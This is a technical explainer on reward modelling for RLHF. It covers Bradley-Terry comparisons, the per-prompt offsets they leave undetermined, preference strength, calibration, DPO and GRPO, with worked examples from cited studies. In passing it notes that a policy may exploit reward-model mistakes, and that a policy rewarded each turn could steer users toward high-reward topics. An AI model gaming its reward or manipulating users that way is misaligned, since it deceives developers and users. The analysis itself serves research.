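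Seeing two responses together may change the ratings annotators give them. In another test, Bansal and colleagues had annotators rate both responses in a pair side by side. When converted into comparisons, these ratings disagreed with the ratings of single responses on 58% of 500 pairs. They don't report how often ratings would disagree if people repeated the same task, so noise could again account for much of the difference.

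The researchers then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to choose the best of 64 responses to each prompt. They measured how often people preferred the chosen responses to a reference model's. When people compared responses directly, those chosen by the model trained on comparisons beat the reference model's 45.1% of the time, versus 39.2% for those chosen by the model trained on ratings. When people rated responses separately, the model trained on ratings was ahead by less than one percentage point, a difference too small to mean much on 553 prompts.

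The evaluation format still affected the results when the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons before training. This suggests that at least part of the effect comes from how GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the responses rather than from the training loss.

### Newer tests with people and models

More recent work finds the same mismatch in stronger models. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 language models as judges on 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy set, the answers came from six models of very different ability. In the hard set, one model wrote all six. Each judge's scores agreed with its own pairwise choices on 46% to 78% of the easy pairs. On the hard pairs, the highest agreement was 41.5%, for GPT-5-Chat.

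Scores and pairwise choices disagree partly because the choices are unstable. GPT-5-Chat gave inconsistent answers on 44% of hard pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the responses. But instability doesn't explain all of the disagreement. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most stable judge, with inconsistent answers on 25% of hard pairs, yet its scores matched its choices on only 32.5% of hard pairs. Ties are a likely reason, because a judge often gives the same score to several answers from one model.

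People's comparisons also conflicted when the format stayed the same. Feng and colleagues recruited 20 graduate students to compare pairs of answers to 50 questions, and showed the two orders of each pair to different students. The students' judgments conflicted on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones.

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found widespread ties when language models rated responses one at a time. Two of the judges gave average scores between 7 and 8 even to the rejected responses, which left little room to score better ones higher. The scores were also noisy, and when the researchers asked for the same rating ten times, at least 20% of the ratings differed from the judge's most common answer.

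Most of the disagreement between ratings and direct comparisons comes from close pairs. Bansal and colleagues found larger rating gaps between responses when the two formats agreed on the winner than when they disagreed. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that a model's inconsistency and its disagreement with people both depend on how close the responses are, and that the pairs that cause most of the inconsistency often matter least for recovering a ranking.

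That is reassuring for someone ranking models of very different ability. It is less reassuring for a developer who samples several responses from one model and trains on the differences between them, because most of those pairs will be close.

### What the conversion loses and what the raters never recorded

Both summaries in the earlier four-prompt example received a 3. If the rater thought they were equally good, dropping the pair discards a real tie. If the rater slightly preferred A but had no score between 3 and 4, that preference was lost when the rater gave both a 3. A finer scale or a direct comparison might have recorded it, but no method of converting the ratings can recover it.

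If the rater compared the two dosage answers directly, they would report only that A is better, not that both are poor. Direct comparisons may order answers more accurately than converted ratings do, but they also leave out how good the answers to a prompt are overall.

Keeping the original scores doesn't remove random errors or changes in the rater's criteria, because both affect the scores themselves. A developer who kept the ratings can recover whatever the conversion discarded, but needs new judgments to learn about differences the raters never recorded.

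## Why do scores learned from comparisons lack a common scale across prompts?

A reward model trained only on comparisons still gives every response a score. But each comparison is between responses to the same prompt, so the training data don't show how high one prompt's scores should be relative to another's. If the model gives a dosage answer 4 and a recipe 3, the data can't support the conclusion that the dosage answer is better.

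### One free number for each prompt

Write r(x, y) for the reward that a model gives to response y on prompt x. Let c(x) be any function of the prompt alone, and add it to every reward:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

For two responses A and B to the same prompt, the added term cancels:

r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = r(x, A) + c(x) − r(x, B) − c(x) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on this difference, so r and r′ have the same loss on every training example. The sign of the difference determines which response ranks higher, so r and r′ also rank the responses to each prompt in the same order and have the same within-prompt accuracy. This holds however large c(x) is and however erratically it varies across prompts.

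The reverse is also true. Suppose two reward models give the same win probability for every pair of responses to a prompt. Because σ is strictly increasing, the two models must also have the same reward gaps, which means that

r′(x, A) − r(x, A) = r′(x, B) − r(x, B)

The models' scores therefore differ by the same amount for every response to the prompt. Even with unlimited comparisons and exact win probabilities, a developer could not determine one number for each prompt, the constant added to the scores of all its responses.

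The earlier change from rewards of 2 and 1 to rewards of 12 and 11 was such a shift, with c(x) = 10. The table applies it to the dosage prompt and other shifts to the remaining prompts from the four-prompt example. The unshifted rewards equal the ratings.

| Prompt | Unshifted rewards (A, B) | c(x) | Shifted rewards (A, B) | Win probability of A in both cases | Squared error of shifted rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
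| Drug dosage | 2, 1 | 10 | 12, 11 | 0.731 | 200 |
| Recipe | 5, 4 | −4 | 1, 0 | 0.731 | 32 |
| Code fix | 5, 1 | 0 | 5, 1 | 0.982 | 0 |
| Summary | 3, 3 | 2 | 5, 5 | 0.500 | 8 |

Both sets of rewards have a total Bradley-Terry loss of 0.645 on the three comparisons, but the total regression loss is 0 for the unshifted rewards and 240 for the shifted ones. The shifted rewards rank two unsafe dosage answers above everything else and score neither of the good recipes higher than the broken code fix.

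Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, want a reward model to order any two prompt-response pairs correctly, even when the prompts differ. This is a stricter goal than within-prompt accuracy. The shifted rewards fail badly at it, but no comparison within a prompt would reveal the failure.

### Leagues that never play each other

When two football leagues never play each other, the results within each league show how its teams compare, but not whether the champion of one league would beat the bottom team of the other. More matches within each league wouldn't help.

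Comparisons between responses form a *graph*, in which each response is a point and a line joins any two responses that a rater has compared. Every line joins two responses to the same prompt, so the graph splits into separate pieces, called *connected components*, with at least one for each prompt. Within a component, the comparisons give some information about the gaps between scores, but nothing fixes where zero is, so each component has its own zero.

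When the graph is connected, requiring the scores to add up to zero leaves only one best fit, a fact that *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) uses in its analysis of Bradley-Terry models. A graph with 10,000 components needs 10,000 such rules, one for each component, and none of them can come from the comparisons.

Public leaderboards can score language models on a common scale because each model appears in many comparisons. Sun and colleagues cite one with more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, they note, each response usually appears in only one comparison, so *N* responses come with *N*/2 comparisons. Linking all *N* responses would take at least *N* − 1. The 7,221 pairs that *HelpSteer2* kept for DPO form 7,221 separate components, or groups with no comparisons between them. *UltraFeedback* has up to six comparisons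 per prompt but none between prompts, so its 63,967 prompts still form at least 63,967 components.

Comparing a response to one prompt with a response to another would join two components, so three such comparisons could connect all four prompts in the example. Judging recipe B better than dosage answer A would be enough to rule out the shifts in the table, but we still wouldn't know how much better the recipe is.

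Sun and colleagues argue that the Bradley-Terry model does not require both responses to answer the same prompt, and that comparing across prompts may produce more accurate labels. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, and raters make fewer mistakes when the gap is large. In one of their worked examples, raters label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. If average response quality varied as much between prompts as quality varies among responses to a single prompt, the same calculation would give about 72.5% for cross-prompt pairs.

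In tests with six language models and two datasets, using 40,000 comparisons each time, reward models trained on cross-prompt comparisons were better at picking the best of many responses to a prompt. The benefit was large when the responses to each prompt were similar in quality and small when their quality already differed widely.

These experiments don't show that cross-prompt comparisons produce a sound common scale. They only tested how well the reward models chose among responses to the same prompt, where prompt levels cancel. The comparison labels also came from an existing reward model with added noise, not from human raters. A reward model can compare a recipe with a dosage answer because it gives each a number, but if it learned those numbers from same-prompt comparisons, its own prompt levels may be arbitrary. People might also find it hard to compare responses to such different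 prompts.

### Where the learned levels come from

Training gives each prompt a level, even though the comparisons don't determine one. Suppose first that a model stores a separate reward for every response and that all of them start at zero. Each training step on a comparison raises the winner's reward and lowers the loser's by the same amount, so the average for the prompt stays at zero. The starting values therefore set every prompt level to zero. The dosage answers might end up with rewards of 0.5 and −0.5, and so might the recipes.

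Regularisation, which penalises large values during training, has a similar effect. Rewards of 12 and 11, 2 and 1, and 0.5 and −0.5 all have a gap of 1, but their squares add up to 265, 5 and 0.5. A penalty on the squares therefore favours the rewards centred on zero.

Real reward models don't store separate rewards. They use the same parameters for every prompt, which is how they can score responses that no rater has compared. Sun and colleagues compare this to predicting a sports team's strength from its players and funding before it has played a match. A simple version is

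r(x, y) = a · u(x) + b · v(x, y)

where u(x) describes the prompt alone, v(x, y) describes the response in light of the prompt, and a and b are weights. Subtracting the rewards of two responses to the same prompt removes a · u(x). The comparisons therefore never change a, which keeps its starting value unless regularisation shrinks it. They do change b, and the model then applies b to every prompt.

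This can produce sensible prompt levels. Suppose v counts serious errors, and the model learns from comparisons that each error lowers the score by one point. Dosage answers with three and four errors get −3 and −4, and recipes with no errors and one error get 0 and −1. The averages are 3 points apart, as the prompt levels were in the original ratings, although no rater compared a recipe with a dosage answer.

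The same process can also produce misleading levels. Suppose longer answers usually win, and the model learns to give one point per 100 words. Dosage answers of 400 and 300 words get 4 and 3, and recipes of 200 and 100 words get 2 and 1. The gaps within each prompt are the same as before, so the scores fit the comparisons equally well, but the unsafe dosage answers now score higher than the recipes.

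*Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies features, such as length, that affect the reward in the same way for every prompt. It splits the reward into a part that depends only on the response and a part that depends on the response and the prompt together. Unlike c(x), the response-only part differs between A and B, so it stays in the comparison and affects the loss.

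Researchers took response pairs that a released reward model had seen in training and replaced the prompts with unrelated ones from the same dataset. The gaps between the paired responses' rewards stayed centred near their original values. A model can apparently fit many comparisons while making little use of the prompt. A model that did not use the prompt at all would have a common scale of sorts, because it would always give the same text the same reward. That scale would measure general features of the text, not how well the response answered the prompt.

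Mao and colleagues also built a dataset in which the longer response won 80% of the time. Ordinary training on it quickly produced a preference for longer responses. When they concentrated training on pairs where the response-only part of the reward did not strongly favour the winner, average accuracy on a standard benchmark rose from 50.6% to 55.8%. Better use of the prompt may well improve prompt levels too, but the benchmark measures only how responses to the same prompt are ordered, and the method uses only reward gaps.

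### Predictable levels are not necessarily correct

Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, found that a reward model's average score for a new prompt can be predicted, so c(x) is not pure noise. For each of 4,000 prompts, they sampled 32 responses from each of five language models, scored them with three reward models trained on the Bradley-Terry loss, and averaged the scores for each prompt. They then fitted a linear model to predict the average from a numerical summary of the prompt, without using the responses.

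For one of the reward models, the predictions explained 46% to 59% of the variation on new prompts, depending on which language model had written the responses. Some of the explained variation came from differences between kinds of prompt. The predictions explained only 19% to 34% of the variation among mathematics prompts.

The researchers offer two possible reasons, both of which they call speculation. Reward models start as pretrained language models, and their training data has many prompts with few responses each, which may encourage a single scale. Some kinds of response, such as refusals, may also lose on almost every prompt, so the model learns to give them low rewards everywhere.

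The results show that prompt levels are systematic, but the levels may still be wrong. For example, a model that added one point for every question about cooking would have predictable levels. The average reward also combines c(x) with the quality of the responses, and the experiment can't separate the two.

Hasanaliyev and colleagues also used their predictions to send each prompt to the language model with the highest expected reward, after allowing for cost. This worked better than sending every prompt in a category to the model with the best average in that category. But the choice is between models answering the same prompt, so c(x) cancels again. The method would work equally well with any values of c(x), as long as the predictions remained accurate.

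### How comparisons reveal preference strength

Preference strength is a different problem, because the size of the gap does affect the Bradley-Terry loss. The model infers the gap from how often each response wins. If A beats B in a share p of many comparisons, the best-fitting gap is

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = log( p / (1 − p) )

A response that wins three times out of four gets a lead of 1.10, and one that wins 99 times out of 100 gets 4.60. The method relies on raters making mistakes or disagreeing more often when the responses are close. If a rater were perfectly consistent, even repeated comparisons wouldn't distinguish the narrow lead between the dosage answers from the wide one between the code fixes.

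Most datasets don't have repeated comparisons. If A wins the only comparison, the observed share is 100%, and the formula gives an infinite gap. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows, from 0.313 at a gap of 1 to 0.0067 at 5 and 0.000045 at 10, and never reaches a minimum. The same thing happens in larger datasets whenever the model can put every training pair in the right order (statisticians call such data *separable*), because it can then reduce the loss further by scaling up all the rewards.

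In practice, the gap stays finite because something else limits it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that the strength of each training update is proportional to 1 − σ(gap), which shrinks towards zero as the model becomes confident. This is 0.27 at a gap of 1 and 0.0067 at a gap of 5, so training slows down and may end before the gap gets very large. Regularisation can also stop the growth. If a developer adds a penalty of λ times the squared gap to the loss for one comparison, the best gap depends on λ:

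| λ | Best gap after one win | Implied win probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.76 |
| 0.01 | 2.8 | 0.94 |
| 0.001 | 4.7 | 0.99 |

Every row records the same thing, that one answer beat another, so the dosage answers and the code fixes would get the same fitted gap. The size of that gap reflects the penalty the developer chose, not how much better the winner was.

Similar training pairs can supply some of the missing information about preference strength. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) observes that models trained on single binary choices have to learn strength entirely by generalising between comparisons. Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs in which one code fix works and the other doesn't, and the working fix wins 98 times. A network that treats these pairs as alike would learn a score gap of about 3.9. If the dataset also had 100 pairs of dosage answers that differed slightly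 in clarity, and the clearer one won 73 times, the network would learn a gap of about 1. Kaufmann and colleagues report that ordinary Bradley-Terry models pick up significant information about strength.

How well this works depends on which pairs the network treats as similar. A network flexible enough to memorise each pair could order them all correctly, and the gaps between scores could again grow without limit. Sun and colleagues mention a related warning from earlier work that DPO can overfit when the sampled preferences are deterministic.

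Large score gaps are also hard to estimate from win frequencies. Raising a win probability from 0.50 to 0.51 widens the gap by 0.04, but raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 widens it by 0.70. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in quality. This conflicts somewhat with their argument for cross-prompt comparisons, which produce more accurate labels because the responses are further apart in quality.

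Even complete information about preference strength would not determine the level of each prompt's scores. *ResponseRank* trains on comparisons sorted by strength, using signals such as how quickly a person chose. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a classic result that, under certain conditions, the order of all the differences in value between items determines the values up to a choice of zero and unit. But that result allows differences between any two items. If every difference is between responses to the same prompt, adding c(x) to the scores of all responses to prompt x changes none of the differences, so the zero can still vary from prompt to prompt.

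### Two kinds of calibration

A forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on 70% of the days for which the forecast gave a 70% chance of rain. Reward models can be calibrated in two ways. *Pairwise calibration* means that predicted win probabilities match observed frequencies. For every probability p,

P( A beats B | σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ) = p ) = p

*Absolute calibration* means that a given reward corresponds to the same quality on every prompt. For every reward s and every prompt x,

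E[ quality of y | r(x, y) = s, prompt x ] = h(s)

where h is one increasing function for all prompts. Replacing quality with the chance that a response is acceptable gives the version that a developer needs to set one acceptance threshold for all prompts.

A reward model can have pairwise calibration without absolute calibration. Adding c(x) to the rewards of a model that has both doesn't change the win probabilities, so the model still has pairwise calibration. But the expected quality at a reward of s is now h(s − c(x)), which differs between prompts. In the earlier table, the working code fix and both summaries have a shifted reward of 5, although the rater gave the fix a 5 and each summary a 3.

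Absolute calibration doesn't guarantee pairwise calibration either. If a developer multiplies every reward by 10, a given reward still corresponds to the same quality on every prompt. But the predicted chance that the better dosage answer wins rises from 73% to more than 99.9%, even though raters choose it no more often than before.

Pairwise calibration can also hide errors that cancel out across different kinds of prompts. Suppose a model gives the favoured response an 80% chance of winning in many pairs, half of them for code prompts and half for poems. If that response wins 90% of the time on code and 70% of the time on poems, the model is calibrated overall, but its predictions are too low for code and too high for poems.

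Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured a related kind of calibration in released reward models. They used RewardBench 2, a benchmark on which a reward model has to pick the best of four responses. They turned the four rewards into probabilities with a standard extension of the Bradley-Terry model:

P( response i is best ) = exp( rᵢ ) / ( exp( r₁ ) + exp( r₂ ) + exp( r₃ ) + exp( r₄ ) )

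They then grouped predictions with similar probabilities and compared the average prediction in each group with how often the predicted outcome occurred. The *expected calibration error* is the average of these differences, weighted by group size. If a model gave certain responses a 90% chance of being best, and 70% of them were, that group would have an error of 20 percentage points.

Reward models with better calibration also tended to be more accurate. This relationship was strongest in the categories that test safety and whether a response stays on topic, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that small mistakes there can make a whole response wrong, so a model's confidence is a poorer guide to correctness.

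These measurements cover only the choice of the best response, and Thies and colleagues prove that calibration for top choices doesn't guarantee calibration for pairs. They also don't determine whether poor calibration harms language models trained on the rewards. The measurements don't test absolute calibration, because adding c(x) to all four rewards multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount, which leaves the fraction unchanged. A reward model could have a calibration error of zero on this test and still give unsafe dosage answers higher rewards than good recipes.

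## Does the missing information matter when a language model is trained on the reward?

The *policy* is the language model that developers train on a reward model's scores. It usually doesn't need the prompt level, because it chooses how to answer a prompt, not which prompt to answer. For example, adding ten points to every answer to a dosage question doesn't favour one answer over another.

Preference strength is harder to do without. Training adjusts one set of parameters for all prompts, so a change that improves the code fixes may make the recipes worse. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much better the code gets and how much worse the recipes get.

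### Why prompt levels cancel

A policy trained only to maximise its reward may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the full textbook, describes the reward as at best a proxy for the real goal. Developers therefore usually penalise the policy for moving away from a *reference policy*, which is normally the same model before this stage of training. For a prompt x, training maximises

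E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here π(y|x) and π_ref(y|x) are the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy give response y to prompt x. The KL divergence is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

To find the best policy, define

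π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for r(x, y) and substituting the result into the objective gives

−β · KL( π ‖ π\* ) + β log Z(x)

The second term is the same for every policy, and the first is highest when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy. This standard result also appears in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024).

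Adding c(x) to every reward for a prompt multiplies both the top and the bottom of the fraction by exp( c(x) / β ), so π\* stays the same.

For example, suppose β is 1 and the reference policy gives the better of two answers 10% of the time. Rewards of 2 and 1 for the dosage answers raise that share to 23%, and so do rewards of 12 and 11, because adding the same amount to both rewards has no effect. The larger gap between rewards of 5 and 1 for the code fixes raises the share to 86%.

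A real network can't reach π\* separately for every prompt, because it uses the same parameters for all of them. The offset still cancels, since it adds the same amount to the objective for every policy the network could represent. This stops being true if the policy can influence its own prompts. In a long conversation, for example, a policy rewarded at every turn could gain by steering the user towards topics with a high c(x).

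DPO relies on the same cancellation. It writes the reward as β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x) and substitutes this into the Bradley-Terry loss. As *BA-DPO* (2026) notes, Z(x) cancels in the difference between the two rewards. DPO therefore avoids computing Z(x), which would require summing a term for every possible response.

### What offsets do in practice

Training algorithms work with a sample of responses, so an offset that cancels on average can still make individual updates noisier. Suppose the policy gives each dosage answer, A or B, half the time, and one parameter controls the log-odds of A over B. In the simplest algorithm, ignoring the KL penalty, each sampled answer changes the parameter in proportion to its reward times +0.5 for A or −0.5 for B.

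With rewards of 2 and 1, the updates are +1 and −0.5, which average +0.25. With rewards of 12 and 11, the updates are +6 and −5.5, which also average +0.25. But their standard deviation is 7.7 times as large, so estimating the average with the same precision would take about 59 times as many samples.

Subtracting the prompt's average reward solves the problem. In either case, the remaining rewards are 0.5 and −0.5, and both samples give an update of +0.25. *Proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a widely used algorithm, trains a *value function* to estimate this average. Large, erratic offsets give the value function more to learn, and its errors make the updates noisier. Hasanaliyev and colleagues successfully predicted average rewards, which suggests that a value function could learn much of a typical offset.

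A more serious problem arises when the offset depends on the response as well as the prompt. *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025; a different group from the one behind *HelpSteer2*) examines prompts that request a particular format, such as an advertisement or a technical article. If every training response uses the requested format, the comparisons contain no evidence that an article is a bad answer to a request for an advertisement. The reward model may then learn to score articles highly whatever the prompt asks for.

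A reward model's preference for a format cancels out in the training comparisons, where both responses have the same format. It doesn't cancel out during policy training, because the policy can try other formats. In one test, the prompt asked for an advertising phrase about healthy eating. An ordinary reward model scored a technical article at −3.01 and an advertisement at −3.15, so training a policy on those scores would slightly favor the article.

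Wang and colleagues added a second output to the reward model that predicts a prompt's average reward from the prompt alone. A penalty during reward-model training keeps the rewards close to this prediction, and they subtract the prediction from the reward during PPO. Their corrected reward model gave the advertisement −4.19 and the article −5.76. The subtraction can't have changed the order, because it removes the same amount from both scores, so the change must come from training with the penalty.

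The effects on the trained policy were mixed. Compared with PPO on an ordinary reward model, the correction raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on DROP, a reading test, from 29.5 to 31.6, but lowered its average score on MT-Bench, a conversation test, from 3.09 to 2.98. A version that also corrected for response length scored 3.67 on MT-Bench. These results don't measure how much harm a pure prompt offset does. The researchers cite earlier work for the claim that subtracting the prediction reduces noise in PPO, but they don't measure the noise.

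### Trading one prompt against another

Suppose a developer has to choose between two policies. The first gives the better code fix, and the second gives better dosage and recipe answers.

| Prompt | Rating of first policy's answer | Rating of second policy's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Code fix | 5 | 1 |
| Drug dosage | 1 | 2 |
| Recipe | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 10 | 8 |
| Comparisons won | 1 | 2 |

The first policy has the higher total, but the second wins more comparisons. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum prove that comparisons do not always contain enough information to identify the better policy. No algorithm that receives same-prompt comparisons and a set of available policies can return the one the developer likes best for every set of policies and every possible preference, however many comparisons it receives.

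The proof needs only two policies that differ on two prompts. The first policy is better on the code prompt, and the second is better on the recipe prompt. Two developers agree on which response to each prompt is better, but one cares more about the code and prefers the first policy, while the other cares more about the recipe and prefers the second. Because they agree on every pair of responses, they produce identical comparisons. The algorithm therefore has to return the same policy to both developers, so it must be wrong for one of them.

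Whitfill and Slocum also prove exactly which changes to the rewards leave a developer's ranking of policies the same. If the developer ranks policies by their total expected reward across prompts, two reward functions r and r′ rank all possible policies identically if and only if

r′(x, y) = a · r(x, y) + b(x)

where a is one positive number for all prompts and b(x) can be any function of the prompt. The offset b(x) is free, as it was in the KL calculation, but a can't vary between prompts. If only the recipe ratings in the table were multiplied by 10, the second policy would lead by 53 to 46, although every comparison would have the same winner.

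The difference between two ratings therefore keeps everything the developer needs for this choice if the ratings use a common unit, but the sign of the difference alone does not. With a KL penalty, the multiplier a also affects how far the policy moves from the reference, because multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect as dividing β by 10. A developer can adjust β to compensate for one common factor, but not for a different unknown factor on every prompt.

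Some evidence suggests that training makes such trade-offs. During a DPO run, the average loss on 100 validation examples fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. Noise may explain some of these increases.

### Measuring preference strength with money

Ordinary ratings may not have the common unit that the theorem requires. A one-point gap between two answers about dosage may matter much more than a one-point gap between two recipes. Whitfill and Slocum also point out that a 5 is not literally five times as good as a 1. They therefore asked people for their *willingness to pay*, the most they would spend to get the better response instead of the worse one.

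Five people gave more than 25,000 such judgments on response pairs from two existing collections. They reported that each judgment took about 6% to 10% longer than just choosing a winner. The researchers divided each person's amounts by their standard deviation so that someone who always named large sums would not count for more. They then compared ordinary DPO with a version that fits the reward gap to the stated amount.

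In the first experiment, each case involved two models that differed on only three prompts. Labelers judged the responses to each prompt and then said which model they preferred overall. The version that used payments selected the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO. The methods made different selections in only 48 cases, so knowing only the order of the responses usually led to the same selection. In those 48 cases, the payment version was right 44 times and ordinary DPO 16 times. If labelers preferred the two models equally, both methods were counted as right.

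The second experiment tests the conversion most directly. The researchers scored *UltraFeedback* response pairs with a reward model, then trained one policy on the score gaps and another only on which response scored higher. The policy trained on gaps improved on the untrained model's average reward by about 50% more than the other did. It also did better after 2,000 training steps than the other did after more than 14,000. The size of the gap contained information useful for increasing that model's reward, though the two policies also had different loss functions, which may explain part of the difference.

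Results with the human payments were less convincing. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's responses with GPT-4's, the win rate rose from 3.8% with ordinary DPO to 5.9% with payments. Both models lost the great majority of comparisons, and the researchers report no margin of error for the difference.

On held-out pairs, the two models favoured the labelers' preferred response 51.1% and 51.6% of the time, barely above chance. Giving more weight to pairs with larger payments widened the gap slightly, with the models at 52.8% and 56.7%. The unweighted results also depended heavily on β. They were 50% and 65% at β = 0.01, but both fell below chance, to 34%, at β = 0.25.

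### How much does the impossibility theorem rule out?

The theorem rules out an algorithm that works for every possible preference, but it doesn't establish how often a good algorithm fails with the preferences developers actually have. If the gaps are similar across prompts, counting wins will usually pick the right policy. Ordinary DPO's 83.3% success rate in the first experiment is some evidence of that.

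Errors are more worrying if one policy tends to win on trivial differences and lose on important ones. Whitfill and Slocum used another language model to sort held-out pairs by whether the better response's advantage was in style or substance. Ordinary DPO did better on style (66.7% against 55.6%), and the payment version did slightly better on substance (47.2% against 44.8%).

The proof also assumes that the two developers' comparisons are identical. They may differ over repeated choices, because when raters make mistakes, how often an option wins can indicate how strongly raters prefer it.

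Whitfill and Slocum reply that win frequencies may reflect how obvious a difference is rather than how much it matters. Nearly everyone would choose a text without a glaring spelling mistake over one with it, and correct medical advice over dangerous advice. The Bradley-Terry model would give these pairs similar gaps in score, although the second difference matters far more. Their objection seems right to the extent that the developer cares about consequences that don't affect how often raters make mistakes.

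Their statistical evidence against the Bradley-Terry model is weaker. They observe that the payments across the dataset don't follow the logistic distribution they say the model implies. But the model uses a logistic curve to describe repeated choices about one pair, and it doesn't restrict how the gaps vary from pair to pair.

Other kinds of comparison may help too. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) infers preference strength from judgments about which of two preferences is stronger, a kind of data the theorem doesn't cover. Such judgments could show that the gap between the code fixes is larger than either of the other two gaps, but not necessarily that it is larger than their sum, which is what the developer in the example needs to know.

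Willingness to pay also has problems. Nobody in the study actually paid, and people may be careless with hypothetical money. Exaggerating every amount by the same factor is harmless because it only changes a, but exaggerating more on some topics than others would distort the trade-offs. A labeler might also offer little for advice about a drug they don't take, even though the developer cares a lot about getting it right. On a small set of shared examples, the labelers agreed only about 67% of the time.

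### When the training algorithm discards the gaps

Even if a reward model has learned preference strength, the training algorithm may remove it. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) does without PPO's value function. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and gives each one an *advantage*, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability:

advantage = ( reward − group mean ) / group standard deviation

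Subtracting the mean removes the prompt offset, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the overall size of the gaps. The dosage rewards, 2 and 1, have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so their advantages are +1 and −1. The code rewards, 5 and 1, have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, so their advantages are also +1 and −1.

Some related algorithms leave out the division. A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts only the group mean. REINFORCE Leave One Out (RLOO) subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group.

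| Prompt | Rewards | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug dosage | 2, 1 | +1, −1 | +0.5, −0.5 | +1, −1 |
| Recipe | 5, 4 | +1, −1 | +0.5, −0.5 | +1, −1 |
| Code fix | 5, 1 | +1, −1 | +2, −2 | +4, −4 |
| Summary | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Dr. GRPO and RLOO give the code fixes advantages four times as large as the dosage answers, while GRPO treats the three prompts with a winner identically. GRPO divides by each prompt's own standard deviation, which replaces the common factor a in Whitfill and Slocum's formula with a different factor for each prompt. Dividing by one standard deviation for the whole batch would keep the factor the same for every prompt.

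Larger groups keep some information about strength within a prompt. Rewards of 5, 4 and 1 have GRPO advantages of about 0.98, 0.39 and −1.37, so the 4 remains closer to the 5 than to the 1. But rewards of 3, 2.75 and 2, whose gaps are a quarter as large, have the same advantages.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify noise. Two summaries with rewards of 3.01 and 3.00 would have advantages of almost +1 and −1, even if the difference came from a tiny error in the reward model. But the division stops prompts with unusually wide reward gaps from dominating training, which may be useful when the reward model was trained on single comparisons and its gaps are unreliable.

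### Pairs in which both responses are poor

Prompt offsets cancel in DPO's loss, but the quality of the chosen responses still matters because the policy learns from their text. The dosage pair contains no safe answer, so training on it makes one unsafe answer more likely relative to another.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derived the policy that minimises the DPO loss when the chosen and rejected responses come independently from two distributions, π_w and π_l:

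π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · ( π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x) )^(1/β)

This policy favours responses that appear more often as winners than as losers, however good they are. If β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference policy, π_l cancels π_ref and leaves π_w, so the trained policy writes responses like the chosen ones. If the chosen dosage answers would all be rated 2, the policy's own answers would also be rated 2.

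The researchers tested how much the chosen response matters, using an 8-billion-parameter model and 41,633 *UltraFeedback* prompts. They ranked five responses to each prompt with a reward model, then built DPO datasets from different combinations of those responses. One of their measures was the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automated benchmark.

When the rejected response was always the worst one, improving the chosen response from the second-worst to the best raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. Changing the rejected response had less effect. When the chosen response was always the best one, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%. These results fit earlier work cited by Pan and colleagues, in which pairing the best response with a random one worked about as well as pairing it with the worst. Tunstall and colleagues picked the rejected responses for *Zephyr* at random,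 which may therefore have done little harm.

Choosing a better winner while keeping the same loser also widens the gap, so the researchers built further datasets to separate the two effects:

| What changed | Change in average reward | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Better chosen responses, large gap | −5.15 to −2.98 | 24.3% to 33.0% |
| Better chosen responses, small gap | −6.59 to −3.56 | 21.3% to 28.4% |
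| Wider gap, same chosen responses | gap from 1.92 to 3.54 | 31.6% to 33.0% |
| Wider gap, same chosen responses | gap from 1.34 to 4.51 | 28.4% to 29.2% |

Raising the reward of the chosen responses by one point increased the win rate by 2.3 to 4.0 percentage points, while widening the gap between chosen and rejected responses by one point increased it by only 0.3 to 0.9. This is good evidence that the quality of the chosen response matters more than the strength of the preference within a pair, at least for this model and benchmark. But the quality scores came from a reward model, so the result depends on how well those scores match human judgments.

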